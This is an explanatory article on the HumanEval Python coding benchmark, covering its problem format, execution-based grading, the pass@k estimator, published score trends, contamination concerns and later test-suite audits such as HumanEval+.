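# HumanEval and what its single-function format leaves untested

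## What HumanEval asks a model to do and how it scores the answer

HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python programming problems that researchers use to measure how well a language model writes code. OpenAI published it in 2021 alongside Codex, a GPT language model trained further on public code, and it became the standard reference for comparing code-writing models. Each problem gives the model the signature of one function, which is the line with its name and inputs, and a docstring, which is a written description that usually includes a few worked examples. The model writes the rest of the function. A program then runs the function on a list of test inputs, which often include the docstring's examples, and compares the results with the correct ones. The score usually reported is the probability that a single attempt passes all of a problem's tests, averaged over the 164 problems.

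Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex and HumanEval together in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They wanted to know whether Codex could write standalone functions, which use only built-in features or standard libraries, from English descriptions. They wrote the problems themselves and graded answers by running the code, and both decisions still shape every HumanEval score.

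### Why OpenAI wrote new problems and ran the answers

OpenAI trained Codex on 159 GB of Python files filtered from a May 2020 collection of 54 million public GitHub repositories. A collection that large contains answers to many published exercises. Chen and colleagues found more than ten public repositories with solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and those problems made up part of APPS, another coding test from the same year. A model could do well on such a test by reproducing a solution from its training data. To avoid this, OpenAI's engineers and researchers wrote new problems for HumanEval.

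That precaution was imperfect from the start. Chen and colleagues conceded that writing a problem by hand does not guarantee its novelty, and several of the 164 are textbook exercises, such as finding a greatest common divisor or testing whether a number is prime. It was also temporary. The dataset card for OpenAI's *HumanEval* includes a warning that later collections of GitHub code will probably contain the problems, since OpenAI published them there.

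HumanEval runs the answers to score them, whereas most researchers at the time graded generated code by its resemblance to a reference solution, the correct answer that comes with a problem. A popular measure was BLEU, a machine translation metric that counts the short runs of words two texts share. Resemblance is a poor measure of correctness for code because many different-looking programs do the same job. To check this, Chen and colleagues computed BLEU scores for the HumanEval answers of the largest Codex model, which has 12 billion parameters, and plotted the scores of right and wrong answers separately for four randomly chosen problems. The two distributions overlapped heavily, and wrong programs often scored higher than right ones.

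They therefore counted an answer as correct only if it passed a set of unit tests, which each run the function on one input and compare the result with the expected one. Their main argument was that programmers already judge code this way. Few organisations write all their tests before the program, but most accept new code only after it has passed some tests.

### One problem from prompt to verdict

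Problem 42, `incr_list`, is among the easiest in the set. The model receives only a function signature and a docstring. The signature, `def incr_list(l: list):`, declares a function that takes one list, `l`. The docstring contains the sentence "Return list with elements incremented by 1" and two examples formatted like a Python session. In the first, the input `[1, 2, 3]` produces `[2, 3, 4]`. In the second, the function adds 1 to each number in a list of nine.

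Codex continued the prompt with a one-line body, `return [i + 1 for i in l]`, which adds 1 to each element. The reference solution, `return [(e + 1) for e in l]`, uses a different variable name and an extra pair of parentheses but behaves identically. Changing the plus sign in the reference to a minus would alter only one character but give the wrong answer for every non-empty list.

Grading happens in a small program that OpenAI released with the problems, OpenAI's *human-eval*. The user supplies a file in which each line holds a problem's identifier and one completion. For each line, the program glues together the original prompt, the model's completion, the problem's tests and a final command that applies the tests to the function, and then runs the whole as one ordinary Python script. The tests for `incr_list` are three assertions, statements that halt the script if they turn out false:

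- an empty list must return an empty list;
- `[3, 2, 1]` must return `[4, 3, 2]`;
- a list of nine numbers, which differs from the docstring's second example in one place, must come back with each number one higher.

Codex's line satisfies all three, so the verdict is "passed". A false assertion or any other error gives "failed", and a script that runs too long gives "timed out". There is no partial credit, so a function that gets two of the three right scores the same as one that crashes.

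The prime-number problem, `is_prime`, shows how an answer typically goes wrong. Chen and colleagues printed eight Codex attempts at it, of which three were correct. One of the failures tries every possible divisor from 2 upwards and returns True if none divides the number. This works for whole numbers from 2 on, but 1 has no divisors to try, so the function wrongly returns True. One of the problem's thirteen tests covers this case, as does an example in the docstring, so the attempt fails. Most problems have fewer tests. The average is 7.7, and one problem, `unique`, has a single test.

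Running unreviewed code is risky, particularly when the model that wrote it learned from a site known to host malicious programs. OpenAI ran the Codex samples inside gVisor, software that isolates a program by imitating the host computer's resources instead of sharing them, and used firewall rules to block nearly all network traffic. The released grading program lacks these protections. OpenAI disabled the line that executes the model's code so that users have to find it and read the warning beside it before they can grade anything.

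### From verdicts to pass@k

A language model picks each next piece of text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a correct function on one attempt and a broken one on the next. To account for this, Chen and colleagues scored models with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* answers to a problem passes all its tests, averaged over the problems. They took the measure from earlier work on translating pseudocode into code, where researchers generated exactly *k* answers per problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed. That procedure is noisy, since one lucky answer can change a problem from unsolved to solved.

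Their remedy was to generate more answers than *k* and to calculate what a random choice of *k* would have yielded. Suppose a model produces *n* answers to a problem and *c* of them pass. Then the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The binomial coefficient in the denominator counts the ways to choose *k* answers from the *n*, and the one in the numerator counts the ways to choose *k* answers that are all wrong. Their ratio is the chance that *k* answers chosen at random are all wrong, so one minus the ratio is the chance that at least one is correct.

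If 3 of 10 answers are correct and *k* = 5, there are 252 ways to choose 5 answers, and 21 of them include only wrong answers. The estimate is therefore 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Drawing five answers one at a time without putting any back gives the same result, because the chance that all five are wrong is 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7 × 3/6 = 1/12. For *k* = 1, the formula reduces to *c*/*n*, the share of correct answers, which is 0.3 here.

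Estimating *p*, the probability that a single answer is correct, as the share of correct answers and then computing 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* gives a result that is too low on average. The formula comes from the fact that *k* independent answers all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. In the example it gives 1 − 0.7^5, about 0.83. One example does not settle which formula is better, because either can miss in a given case.

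A small example shows why. Suppose a model is right exactly half the time and pass@2 is estimated from two answers. The true value is 0.75. A quarter of the time both answers are wrong and the shortcut gives 0. Half the time one is right, the estimated *p* is 0.5, and the shortcut gives 0.75. In the remaining quarter both are right and it gives 1. The average is 0.625. The formula of Chen and colleagues gives 0, 1 and 1 in the three cases, which averages to 0.75. The shortcut in effect draws *k* answers with replacement, so it can pick the same wrong answer twice and count it as two independent failures. Drawing without replacement avoids this. Any set of *k* different answers is all wrong with probability exactly (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the average share of all-wrong sets is also (1 − *p*)^*k*.

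Chen and colleagues found that the shortcut's error shrinks as the number of answers grows, but does not fully disappear even with more than five times as many answers as *k*. A laboratory using the shortcut could therefore raise its reported score just by sampling more, which matters when comparing scores. Chen and colleagues used 200 answers per problem for values of *k* up to 100, which makes 32,800 scripts to run for one model. The grading program leaves out pass@*k* when a user supplies fewer than *k* answers, because no unbiased estimate exists.

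A reader cannot calculate pass@10 from a published pass@1 because the problems differ greatly in difficulty. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems at *k* = 1. If every problem had been equally hard for it, ten attempts would have solved about 97% of them, but the measured figure was 46.8%. A single Codex answer passed `incr_list` with probability 0.9, a problem that asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list with probability 0.17, and a decoding problem called `decode_cyclic` with probability 0.005. Even at 0.005, the chance of at least one correct answer in a hundred attempts is roughly 40%.

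High values of *k* also make a model look better than it would in everyday use. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k assumes the user has an oracle that knows the tests and can pick out an answer that works. A programmer who accepts a suggestion in an editor has no such help, so pass@1 is closer to that situation. The best temperature, the setting that controls randomness, also depends on *k*. For one mid-sized Codex model it was 0.2 at *k* = 1 and 0.8 at *k* = 100, because variety helps when only one answer needs to be right.

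### Explicit descriptions and single functions

Two features of HumanEval problems limit what a score can show about programming in general. The problems are *explicit*, meaning that the docstring almost completely specifies what the function must do, and *function-level*, meaning that the whole answer is one function.

In an appendix on specifications, Chen and colleagues argued that researchers had focused on how complex the generated code is and neglected how demanding the request is. A high-level request leaves the model to work out more detailed specifications for itself, including how to divide the program into procedures and how those fit together. A low-level request comes with well-defined constraints, which narrow the range of acceptable programs and shorten the distance between the request and the code, for instance "to one function". They did not place HumanEval on this scale,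 but its problems clearly belong near the lower end.

The problem writers used the docstrings to settle details that a programmer with a vaguer brief would have to ask about or guess. The function `longest` returns the longest string in a list, and its docstring specifies that it should return the first one if there is a tie and `None`, Python's "no value" marker, if the list is empty. The docstring of `closest_integer` gives a rule for numbers halfway between two integers, then explains it again in a note with two more examples. In `vowels_count`, the letter *y* counts as a vowel only at the end of a word.

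Some docstrings do not fully specify what the function should do. The `incr_list` docstring leaves open whether the function may alter the list it receives or must build a new one, and the tests accept both. A few problems include a story. In `numerical_letter_grade`, a teacher has lost the code for her grading scheme, but the docstring gives a full table of grade boundaries, so the model doesn't need the story. The `car_race_collision` docstring leaves more for the model to work out. It describes *n* cars driving one way along an infinite road and *n* driving the other, all at the same speed and all able to keep going after a collision. The function must return the number of collisions. The docstring gives no worked examples, and the model has to work out that every car meets every oncoming car, which makes the answer *n* squared.

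The prompts are explicit partly because of how the answers are scored. Fixed tests accept only one behaviour, so when a description has two sensible readings, a solution based on the wrong one fails. Chen and colleagues met this problem when they collected extra training problems from contest sites and open-source projects. Some prompts said too little about the function, so the tests would have rejected valid solutions. They had Codex attempt each problem 100 times and discarded those it never solved, reasoning that these were either ambiguous or too hard. Anyone who tests loose requests by running code faces the same difficulty.

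The restriction to one function comes partly from how the output is cut. Left alone, a model continues past the end of the function and writes another function or some lines that print results. Chen and colleagues therefore cut the output at the first new line that begins, without indentation, with `def` (which opens a function), `class` (which opens a class, a bundle of data and functions), `if`, `print` or a comment sign. A model cannot write a helper function above the target function, because the prompt has already opened the target. If it writes one below, the cut removes it, and the script crashes when it tries to call the missing helper.

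A model can therefore use several functions only by defining helpers inside the target function, where they are indented and the cut does not remove them. One of the eight printed attempts at `is_prime` does this, though it gives the wrong answer for 1, and several of OpenAI's reference solutions also contain an inner function. No test checks these helpers separately from the outer function.

Later users have kept the restriction. *Programming Capabilities*, a 2025 course assignment at Northeastern University, has students cut off the output at four of the same markers. With chat models, which reply in messages instead of continuing a text, the wording of the request can impose the restriction. EvalScope, a benchmarking toolkit, prompts the model to implement the function and reply with only its code, then extracts the code from the reply.

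In a handful of problems the prompt includes a second function, already finished. There are four among the first 100:

| Problem | Function to write | Finished helper in the prompt | Does the reference solution call the helper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | `make_palindrome` | `is_palindrome` | yes |
| 32 | `find_zero` | `poly`, which evaluates a polynomial | yes |
| 38 | `decode_cyclic` | `encode_cyclic` | yes, twice |
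| 50 | `decode_shift` | `encode_shift` | no |

These problems come closest to making a model build on existing code. In one of them, `decode_cyclic`, the helper scrambles a string by splitting it into groups of three characters and moving the first character of each group to the end. Three such moves restore a group, so the reference solution decodes a string by encoding it twice more. The correct Codex answer that Chen and colleagues printed never calls the helper. It repeats most of the helper's code and moves the characters the other way. Both solutions pass because the tests check only the output. They encode 100 random strings and check that decoding restores each one. So even in these problems a model can ignore the function it is given, and it still writes only one function in each.

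### The first scores

HumanEval caught on because it clearly separated the models of 2021 and left a lot of room for higher scores.

| Model (2021) | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabnine, a commercial autocomplete tool | 2.6% | 4.4% | 7.6% |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters | 6.4% | 11.3% | 21.4% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 11.6% | 15.7% | 27.7% |
| Codex, 300 million parameters | 13.2% | 20.4% | 36.3% |
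| Codex, 12 billion parameters | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% |

Chen and colleagues' abstract gives slightly lower figures of 11.4% for GPT-J with one attempt per problem and 70.2% for the largest Codex with a hundred. GPT-3, the general-purpose model from which Codex descended, solved 0%. GPT-J and GPT-Neo, which were developed outside OpenAI, had trained on a mixture of texts that was about 8% GitHub code, and this was enough for them to solve some of the problems. A Codex model with a twentieth of GPT-J's parameters matched it. Chen and colleagues expected a strong student who had just finished an introductory computer science course to solve a larger fraction of the problems than Codex did.

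GitHub's Python files contain classes, configuration files and scripts as well as functions, and Chen and colleagues suspected that training on this mixture lowered Codex's score on HumanEval, which tests only functions. They collected about 10,000 contest problems and 40,000 functions traced from open-source projects, formatted them like HumanEval problems, removed the ones Codex could not solve, and trained Codex further on the rest. The resulting model, Codex-S, solved 37.7% of HumanEval at the first attempt, nearly nine points more than before. The average gain across model sizes was 6.5 points. Some of the gain may come from better programming, since the extra problems were correct and well tested, while raw GitHub code often is not. Some of it surely comes from practice at this kind of exercise, and a HumanEval score cannot separate the two.

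## What the published scores from 2021 to 2026 show

In 2021, the largest Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval's problems on the first attempt. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of programming with AI assistance, frontier models score at least 95% on both HumanEval and MBPP, a set of 974 short tasks that Google Brain published in 2021.

That rise of more than 65 points is closer to an observational record than a measurement of progress, because nobody ran all the models under the same conditions, and each developer decided whether to publish a score and how to produce it. Better models raise scores, but so do training data that contain the problems and more forgiving ways of extracting code from a reply. The published scores alone are not enough to separate these causes. The most recent scores are also uncertain. In the chart that accompanies *Vibe Coding*, the latest HumanEval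 points are consensus estimates because no single published number exists.

### The climb under one procedure

Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs*, ran sixteen mostly small models through one pipeline, which removes some of these differences. They wanted to see how EngGPT2 compared with the other models. Its Italian developer, Engineering Ingegneria Informatica, sponsored the work. They scored each model on its first attempt and with eight attempts per problem. Nine of the sixteen appear here in order of release.

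| Model | Released | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | January 2024 | 17.8% | 54.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 28.7% | 54.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | September 2024 | 33.9% | 59.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | March 2025 | 76.2% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 80.1% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | April 2025 | 93.3% | 99.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 94.7% | 99.4% |
| Ministral-3-8B | January 2026 | 25.1% | 80.5% |
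| EngGPT2 | 2026 | 45.2% | 92.1% |

Qwen3-4B has a third of the parameters of the largest Codex and solves more than three times as many problems at the first attempt. But release date is a poor guide to the score. Seven of the sixteen models, all from 2024 or later, score below the 28.8% that Codex reached in 2021. It is unlikely that all seven write worse Python than Codex did, so some of these scores probably reflect the evaluation pipeline as much as the model.

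### Which developers still report it

Almost all the frontier AI companies have stopped publishing HumanEval scores. *SLR-Eval* (2026), which introduces a test of software design, surveys the flagship and mid-tier models that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI released between October 2025 and October 2026. Thirty-nine releases came with a score on at least one public coding benchmark, but only one included HumanEval, so at least five of the six companies published no HumanEval score for these models. OpenAI, which created the benchmark, reported a score on it for at most one of its twelve releases.

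Of the 39 releases, 34 report scores on Terminal-Bench, whose tasks the model carries out in a software container, and 20 report scores on SWE-bench Pro, which sets tasks inside existing code projects. Only three of the 26 benchmarks in the survey, HumanEval, BigCodeBench and SciCode, give the model a function header and a docstring, and each appears in one release. Frontier releases now rarely use HumanEval or other benchmarks in its format. The survey excludes small models, for which HumanEval remains common.

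The change began before the survey. Sassella and colleagues tabulated the benchmarks in the papers that introduced several popular open models. Meta's 2024 Llama 3 paper included HumanEval, but the 2025 papers for Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss did not.

Saturation is the obvious reason to drop a test on which every leading model scores about 95%, but missing scores do not prove that developers dropped it for that reason. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), discussing other tests that frontier developers no longer report, notes that a company may also leave out a benchmark because of cost or positioning. Another possible reason is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contains benchmark problems or their solutions. Kadam's *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of 628 studies on the quality of generated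 code, notes that OpenAI gave this reason when it stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software projects, in February 2026.

### How it became the common reference

HumanEval is small, and a computer can grade it automatically. Eight answers to each of its 164 problems make 1,312 short scripts. Eleven of the fifteen models that Sassella and colleagues timed finished the whole run in under an hour on an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor. One model, gpt-oss-20b, took 51 minutes on HumanEval and more than nine hours on RULER, a test of long inputs.

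HumanEval's scoring method, pass@k, spread along with its problems. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, call pass@k the de facto standard for evaluating code generation. HumanEval's popularity then became a reason to use it. New models get a HumanEval score because the models they compete with have one. Sassella and colleagues chose HumanEval as their only coding test because it was the most downloaded one on Hugging Face, which hosts most open models and datasets.

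HumanEval+ keeps all 164 HumanEval problems and adds far more tests. MultiPL-E translates the problems into other programming languages. *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026) includes a version for Pharo, a language with little public code for models to learn from.

### What researchers use it for in 2026

Leading models make almost no mistakes on HumanEval, but the benchmark can still show which stages of training help a smaller model, which has more room to improve. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) scored successive checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an openly documented model with 7 billion parameters. Its pass@k rose gradually during pretraining, the long phase in which a model learns to predict text. It then jumped when the developers fine-tuned the model on example answers and rose again when they trained it on preferences between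 answers. The last stage, reinforcement learning, added little.

Scores also still vary widely among small open models, as the table shows. In the Pharo study, a typical case, researchers hid part of each method, asked models to fill it in, and compared the models before and after extra training on Pharo code. Qwen2.5 Coder 3B's score on the HumanEval+ problems rose from 71.48% to 83.73%.

Researchers also use HumanEval as a fixed set of problems for studying other questions. *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Ashrafi, 2026) tests whether teams of cooperating model calls write more complicated code than a single call. Six set-ups, some with an "analyst" that plans, a "tester" that criticises or a "debugger" that runs the code, each solved all 164 problems with two GPT-4o models. The set-ups fell into two groups, one of which wrote code that was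 50 to 130% more complex than the other's but no more accurate.

In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) varied the wording around each problem without changing the problem itself. They combined three output formats (free text, JSON and XML), three personas and three levels of urgency, the highest of which described a production outage and a threat of job loss. They gave the resulting 27 prompts to five OpenAI models, collecting 22,140 answers in total, and compared the effect of each combination with the sum of its parts' separate effects. In the GPT-4o family, the combinations lowered scores by 3 to 12 points more than that sum predicted. The GPT-4.1 models were resistant to this effect, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, did better when it had to use a structured format.

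Jain and colleagues used HumanEval's problems in an experiment on tokens, the pieces into which software cuts text before a model reads it. The software always cuts a given word the same way, but the vocabulary usually allows other ways. For example, "probable" can be cut into "prob" and "able". They gave OLMo-2 the same prompts cut in unusual ways, switched off the randomness in its output, and counted how often at least one of *k* cuttings led to a correct program. The count rose with *k* much as pass@k does, and the model solved some problems only when the prompt was cut in an unusual way.

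Experiments like these need problems that have clear pass-or-fail results and can be used in every condition, and HumanEval is an easy source of them. They also need a model that sometimes fails, which helps explain why Ashrafi and Jadhav and colleagues used GPT-4o and its contemporaries, which were old by 2026.

### How finely 164 problems can rank models

HumanEval has 164 problems, so each one accounts for 0.61 percentage points. A model that gives one answer per problem can't score exactly 95%, because passing 155 problems gives 94.5% and passing 156 gives 95.1%.

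The uncertainty is much larger than that step. Suppose the 164 problems are a sample from a larger pool of similar ones and the model answers each once. The 95% interval around a score *p* is then approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{164}}$$

A score of 90% has a margin of error of plus or minus 4.6 points, so the model's true rate could plausibly lie between about 85% and 95%. At a score of 95%, the margin is still 3.3 points.

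Comparing two models this way is too pessimistic, because both face the same problems and only those on which they disagree can show which is better. McNemar's test, which Jadhav and colleagues used, works from these disagreements. If *b* problems go only to the first model and *c* only to the second, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and a value above 3.84 counts as significant at the usual 5% level. Take one model that passes 155 problems and another that passes 158. If the second solves five that the first misses and the first solves two that the second misses, the statistic is 9/7, or about 1.3. The three-problem lead could easily be chance.

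When scores are close to 100%, a statistically significant lead is almost impossible. If two models differ on only a few problems, the formula becomes unreliable and it is better to count directly. Equally good models are equally likely to win each of those problems, so one model wins all five out of five by luck about 6% of the time, and all six out of six about 3%. A model at 95.1% has failed eight problems. To beat it by a significant margin, a rival would have to solve at least six of those eight and lose none of the others, which means a score of at least 98.8%. A ranking of leading models at 95%, 96% and 97% therefore carries almost no information. *Vibe Coding* attributes most of the remaining errors to flaws in the dataset, so a small lead may not reflect programming skill at all.

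Sampling several answers per problem makes scores slightly more precise. With eight answers per problem, gpt-oss-20b's score of 94.7% has a standard error of 1.0 point, against roughly 1.7 for a single answer. But the benchmark still has only 164 problems, and Qwen3-4B's score of 93.3%, with a standard error of 1.3, is indistinguishable from gpt-oss-20b's. Larger differences are clear, such as the one between Llama-3.1-8B at 28.7% and Gemma-3-12B at 76.2%.

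### How the evaluation procedure moves the score

Those intervals assume that the pipeline grades every answer correctly, but Sassella and colleagues found that it did not. Several models wrote otherwise working code that contained Unicode characters Python does not accept, such as an invisible zero-width space in the wrong place, and the grader recorded a syntax error. The researchers added a step that strips such characters before the tests run. This is reasonable, since a user would want the working program, but it makes their scores not strictly comparable with those from a pipeline that lacks the step.

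Jadhav and colleagues had a larger version of the same problem. When a model puts code inside a JSON object, it has to write each line break as a special sequence, and models often escape it twice. Without correction, this led to pass rates near zero even when the code was otherwise fine. They wrote an extraction program with several fallback methods and recorded which one it used for each answer, so that they could tell formatting failures from reasoning failures. They ran the ordinary models with a limit of 512 tokens and no randomness, but o3-mini needed 4,096 tokens to hold its hidden reasoning and accepted only a temperature of 1. These different settings could account for some of the difference between o3-mini's score and GPT-4o's.

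The choice of *k* can greatly change a model's score. EngGPT2 scores 45.2% at pass@1 and 92.1% at pass@8. Sassella and colleagues write in their abstract that it scores higher than Moonlight-16B on HumanEval. This is true at pass@8, where Moonlight-16B scores 87.2%, but not at pass@1, where Moonlight-16B scores 61.1%. Their summary of all benchmarks lists EngGPT2 at 68.6% for HumanEval, which is the average of its pass@1 and pass@8 scores, not a pass rate for any one number of attempts.

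They take EngGPT2's jump from 45.2% on one attempt to 92.1% within eight as a sign of substantial underlying ability with unreliable first attempts. The failures could also come from an intermittent fault, such as replies that hit a length limit before the code is finished. Such a fault would spread failures thinly over nearly all the problems, and EngGPT2's failures follow that pattern. If every problem were equally hard for it, it would solve about 99% within eight attempts, not far above the measured figure. Llama-3.1-8B would reach 93% on the same assumption but reached only 54.9%, because it fails the same hard problems repeatedly. EngGPT2 took more than five times as long on the benchmark as Llama-3.1-8B, although the two generate text at similar speeds, so its replies must have been far longer. That is consistent with replies hitting a length limit but doesn't prove it.

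Qwen3's scores are also odd. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 93.3% on HumanEval, 13 points higher than the 8-billion version's 80.1%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the larger model led by 94.3% to 86.8%. A difference in how the two models were tested may explain the HumanEval result, but the scores are not enough to identify it.

### Whether the models have seen the problems

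Researchers can check OpenAI's warning about later GitHub collections directly by searching a model's training data for the 164 prompts and for programs close to their reference solutions, then comparing the model's scores on the problems they find with its scores on the rest. A match does not show that the model remembers the text. A search for exact strings will also miss reworded problems, and this gap grows as developers train on model-written material. *daVinci-LLM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) documents a pool of 598 billion tokens of code for a small open model, 171 billion of them synthetic.

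Anyone can attempt such a search on data that developers have published, but for most models the data are not available. Qin and colleagues point out that the developers of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek release the weights but withhold critical details of the pretraining data, and that GPT, Claude and Gemini can be accessed only through an interface. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) scores model releases on 24 items of disclosure about pretraining. Llama 1 met ten, Llama 3.1 eight, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 four each, and Qwen 2 three. A search of public GitHub collections can show that a closed model *could* have been trained on a problem, since its developer probably used similar data, but not that the developer left the problem in or how many points it added to the score.

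For closed models the evidence has to be indirect, and the best recent example comes from Kadam, who tested ten techniques for improving the quality of generated code on four models, using HumanEval+ to check that the code still worked. On the two strongest models, almost every technique lowered pass@1 below that of a plain single answer. The worst technique, a loop in which an analysis program lists faults in the code and the model revises it, lowered pass@1 by up to 9.94 points. Kadam then repeated the comparison on LiveCodeBench Pro, using programming contests held after all the models' training had ended, and no technique changed correctness by more than the margin of error. Kadam concludes that much of the loss is specific to HumanEval+, and calls the benchmark likely contaminated and near its ceiling.

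Memorisation would explain the pattern well. If a model has memorised a correct solution, any instruction to plan, revise or restructure pulls it away from that solution. On a new contest problem, it has no memorised solution to be pulled away from. But a ceiling effect could produce the same pattern without any memorisation. When a model already solves nearly every problem, revisions can break many correct answers but fix few wrong ones. On harder problems, revisions can fix wrong answers as easily as they break correct ones, and the two effects may cancel. Kadam's comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

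Either explanation complicates experiments that use HumanEval as a fixed set of problems. Giving every condition the same problems cancels out a constant advantage from memorisation, so a difference between two prompts is still real. But it may reflect how well each prompt lets the model recall a solution, and Kadam's results suggest that such effects need not carry over to problems the model has never seen. Few of the 628 studies in Kadam's review addressed contamination.

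## What audits of the 164 problems and their tests found

*Vibe Coding* attributes most of the failures frontier models still have on HumanEval to flaws in the dataset. Several research groups have looked for such flaws. They labelled the problems by topic and difficulty, generated hundreds of extra tests for each one, checked the reference solutions and reread the docstrings. They found many errors in the tests and solutions but disagree about the docstrings.

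### Mostly easy problems on a few topics

Yadav, Beniwal and Singh (2024), in *PythonSaga*, listed 38 programming concepts from three coding-practice websites and had five annotators match HumanEval's problems to them. The annotators were postgraduate computer science students with at least three years' experience of Python and competitive programming, and they worked without internet access or a time limit. For each problem, they chose the one concept most important for solving it and rated the problem easy, medium or hard. They did the same for 164 randomly chosen problems from MBPP.

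Five of the 38 concepts accounted for 72.1% of HumanEval: mathematics, control flow and conditions, basic data structures, variables and data types, and built-in functions. Fourteen never appeared, including object-oriented programming (writing code as classes), linked lists, trees, graphs and backtracking. The 15 advanced concepts together made up only 1.09% of the benchmark, or about two problems. By majority vote, 139 problems (84.8%) were easy, 24 (14.6%) medium and one (0.6%) hard. In MBPP, 89.6% of problems were easy and none were hard.

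The labels are less precise than the reported percentages imply. Annotators could name only one concept per problem, so a problem that needs both sorting and arithmetic counts under one of them, and a concept missing from the tally may still be used in some solutions. Difficulty ratings also depend on the annotator, as Yadav and colleagues acknowledge, and competitive programmers will find most of the exercises easy. All five annotators agreed on 39% of the problems and four of the five on another 29.2%, so they were more divided on nearly a third. A different panel might rate some of the easy problems as medium, but it would still find no problems that need classes or graph algorithms.

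### Eighty times as many tests

Even an easy problem can expose a weak model if its tests are thorough, but HumanEval's are not. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a system that generates more tests for an existing benchmark, and used it to turn HumanEval into HumanEval+.

EvalPlus first prompts ChatGPT for about 30 *seed inputs* per problem. The prompt contains the reference solution, some of the existing test inputs and an instruction to come up with interesting new ones. A language model can follow constraints that a random generator would usually break, such as requiring a string to be a palindrome, but it is too slow and expensive to generate thousands of inputs.

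An ordinary program therefore generates more inputs from the seeds by *type-aware mutation*. It picks a random input from the pool and makes a small change that preserves its data type. It may raise or lower a whole number by 1, or remove, repeat or alter a piece of a string. In a list, it may remove, repeat, add or replace an item, and it can also mutate items by the rules for their types. Each valid new input joins the pool, where the program may pick it for another change. The target was 1,000 additional inputs per problem within an hour.

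Mutation can produce invalid inputs. If a function is defined only for positive numbers, for example, changing 1 to 0 gives an input with no correct output. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote *contracts* for 83 of the 164 problems. A contract is an assertion, such as `assert n > 0`, that valid inputs must satisfy, and EvalPlus discards any input that violates it.

EvalPlus runs the reference solution and the model's answer on the same inputs and fails the answer if any output differs, so nobody has to write down the expected outputs. This method, called differential testing, depends on correct reference solutions, so Liu and colleagues first rewrote and tested all 164 of them.

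HumanEval+ has an average of 764.1 tests per problem, compared with 9.6 for the original HumanEval by the same count. The paper that introduced HumanEval gives 7.7. The two figures for the original probably differ because four problems, including `add`, have tests that try the function on about a hundred random inputs. The average is 9.6 if each random input counts as a test and 7.3 if the random inputs are left out.

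The old tests missed a bug in ChatGPT's answer to problem 58, `common`, which asks for a function that returns the elements two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. The answer found and sorted the shared elements correctly, but its last line passed the result through a set, a Python collection that does not keep its elements in order. The old inputs include `[5, 3, 2, 8]` with `[3, 2]` and `[4, 3, 2, 8]` with `[3, 2, 4]`, where the right answers are `[2, 3]` and `[2, 3, 4]`. In a set this small, standard Python stores whole numbers by their remainder after division by 8, so 2, 3 and 4 come out in order.

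HumanEval+ includes a test in which both lists are `[6, 8, 1]`. The set orders these numbers by their remainders when divided by 8. The remainders of 1, 6 and 8 are 1, 6 and 0, so the set produces 8, 1, 6 instead of the correct 1, 6, 8. The function passed the original tests only because their numbers happened to come out of the set in sorted order.

### What the new tests did to the scores

Liu and colleagues ran 26 models on both sets of tests, and almost every score fell. The largest falls ranged from 19.3% at pass@1 to 28.9% at pass@100. These are relative to the original score, so a drop from 50% to 40% counts as 20%. The table shows results for one answer per problem with randomness switched off.

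| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 20 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 16 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama, 34 billion parameters | 73.2% | 64.6% | 14 |
| Phind-CodeLlama, 34 billion parameters | 71.3% | 67.1% | 7 |
| Code Llama, 34 billion parameters | 51.8% | 42.7% | 15 |
| StarCoder, 15 billion parameters | 34.1% | 29.3% | 8 |

The order of the models changed as well. On the old tests ChatGPT was level with WizardCoder-CodeLlama and ahead of Phind-CodeLlama, two open models, and on the new tests both overtook it. Liu and colleagues present this as a corrected ranking, but the evidence for it is weak, much weaker than the evidence for the general fall in scores. On the new tests WizardCoder leads ChatGPT by two problems out of 164 and Phind leads it by six. The order also depends on how the models answer. When the models sampled answers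 at random, Phind already led ChatGPT on the old tests, by 71.6% to 69.4%, while WizardCoder trailed ChatGPT by about eight points on both sets.

Most of the 764 tests turned out to be redundant. To speed up grading, Liu and colleagues tried several ways of choosing a smaller subset that would work as well. One subset had just enough tests to run every branch of the reference solution, meaning every way its conditions can turn out. GPT-4 scored 86.0% on it, so it exposed only four of the 20 problems that GPT-4 lost on the full set. For another subset, they planted small bugs in the reference solution, such as changing `<` to `≤`, and kept the tests needed to catch them. This subset exposed nine of the 20.

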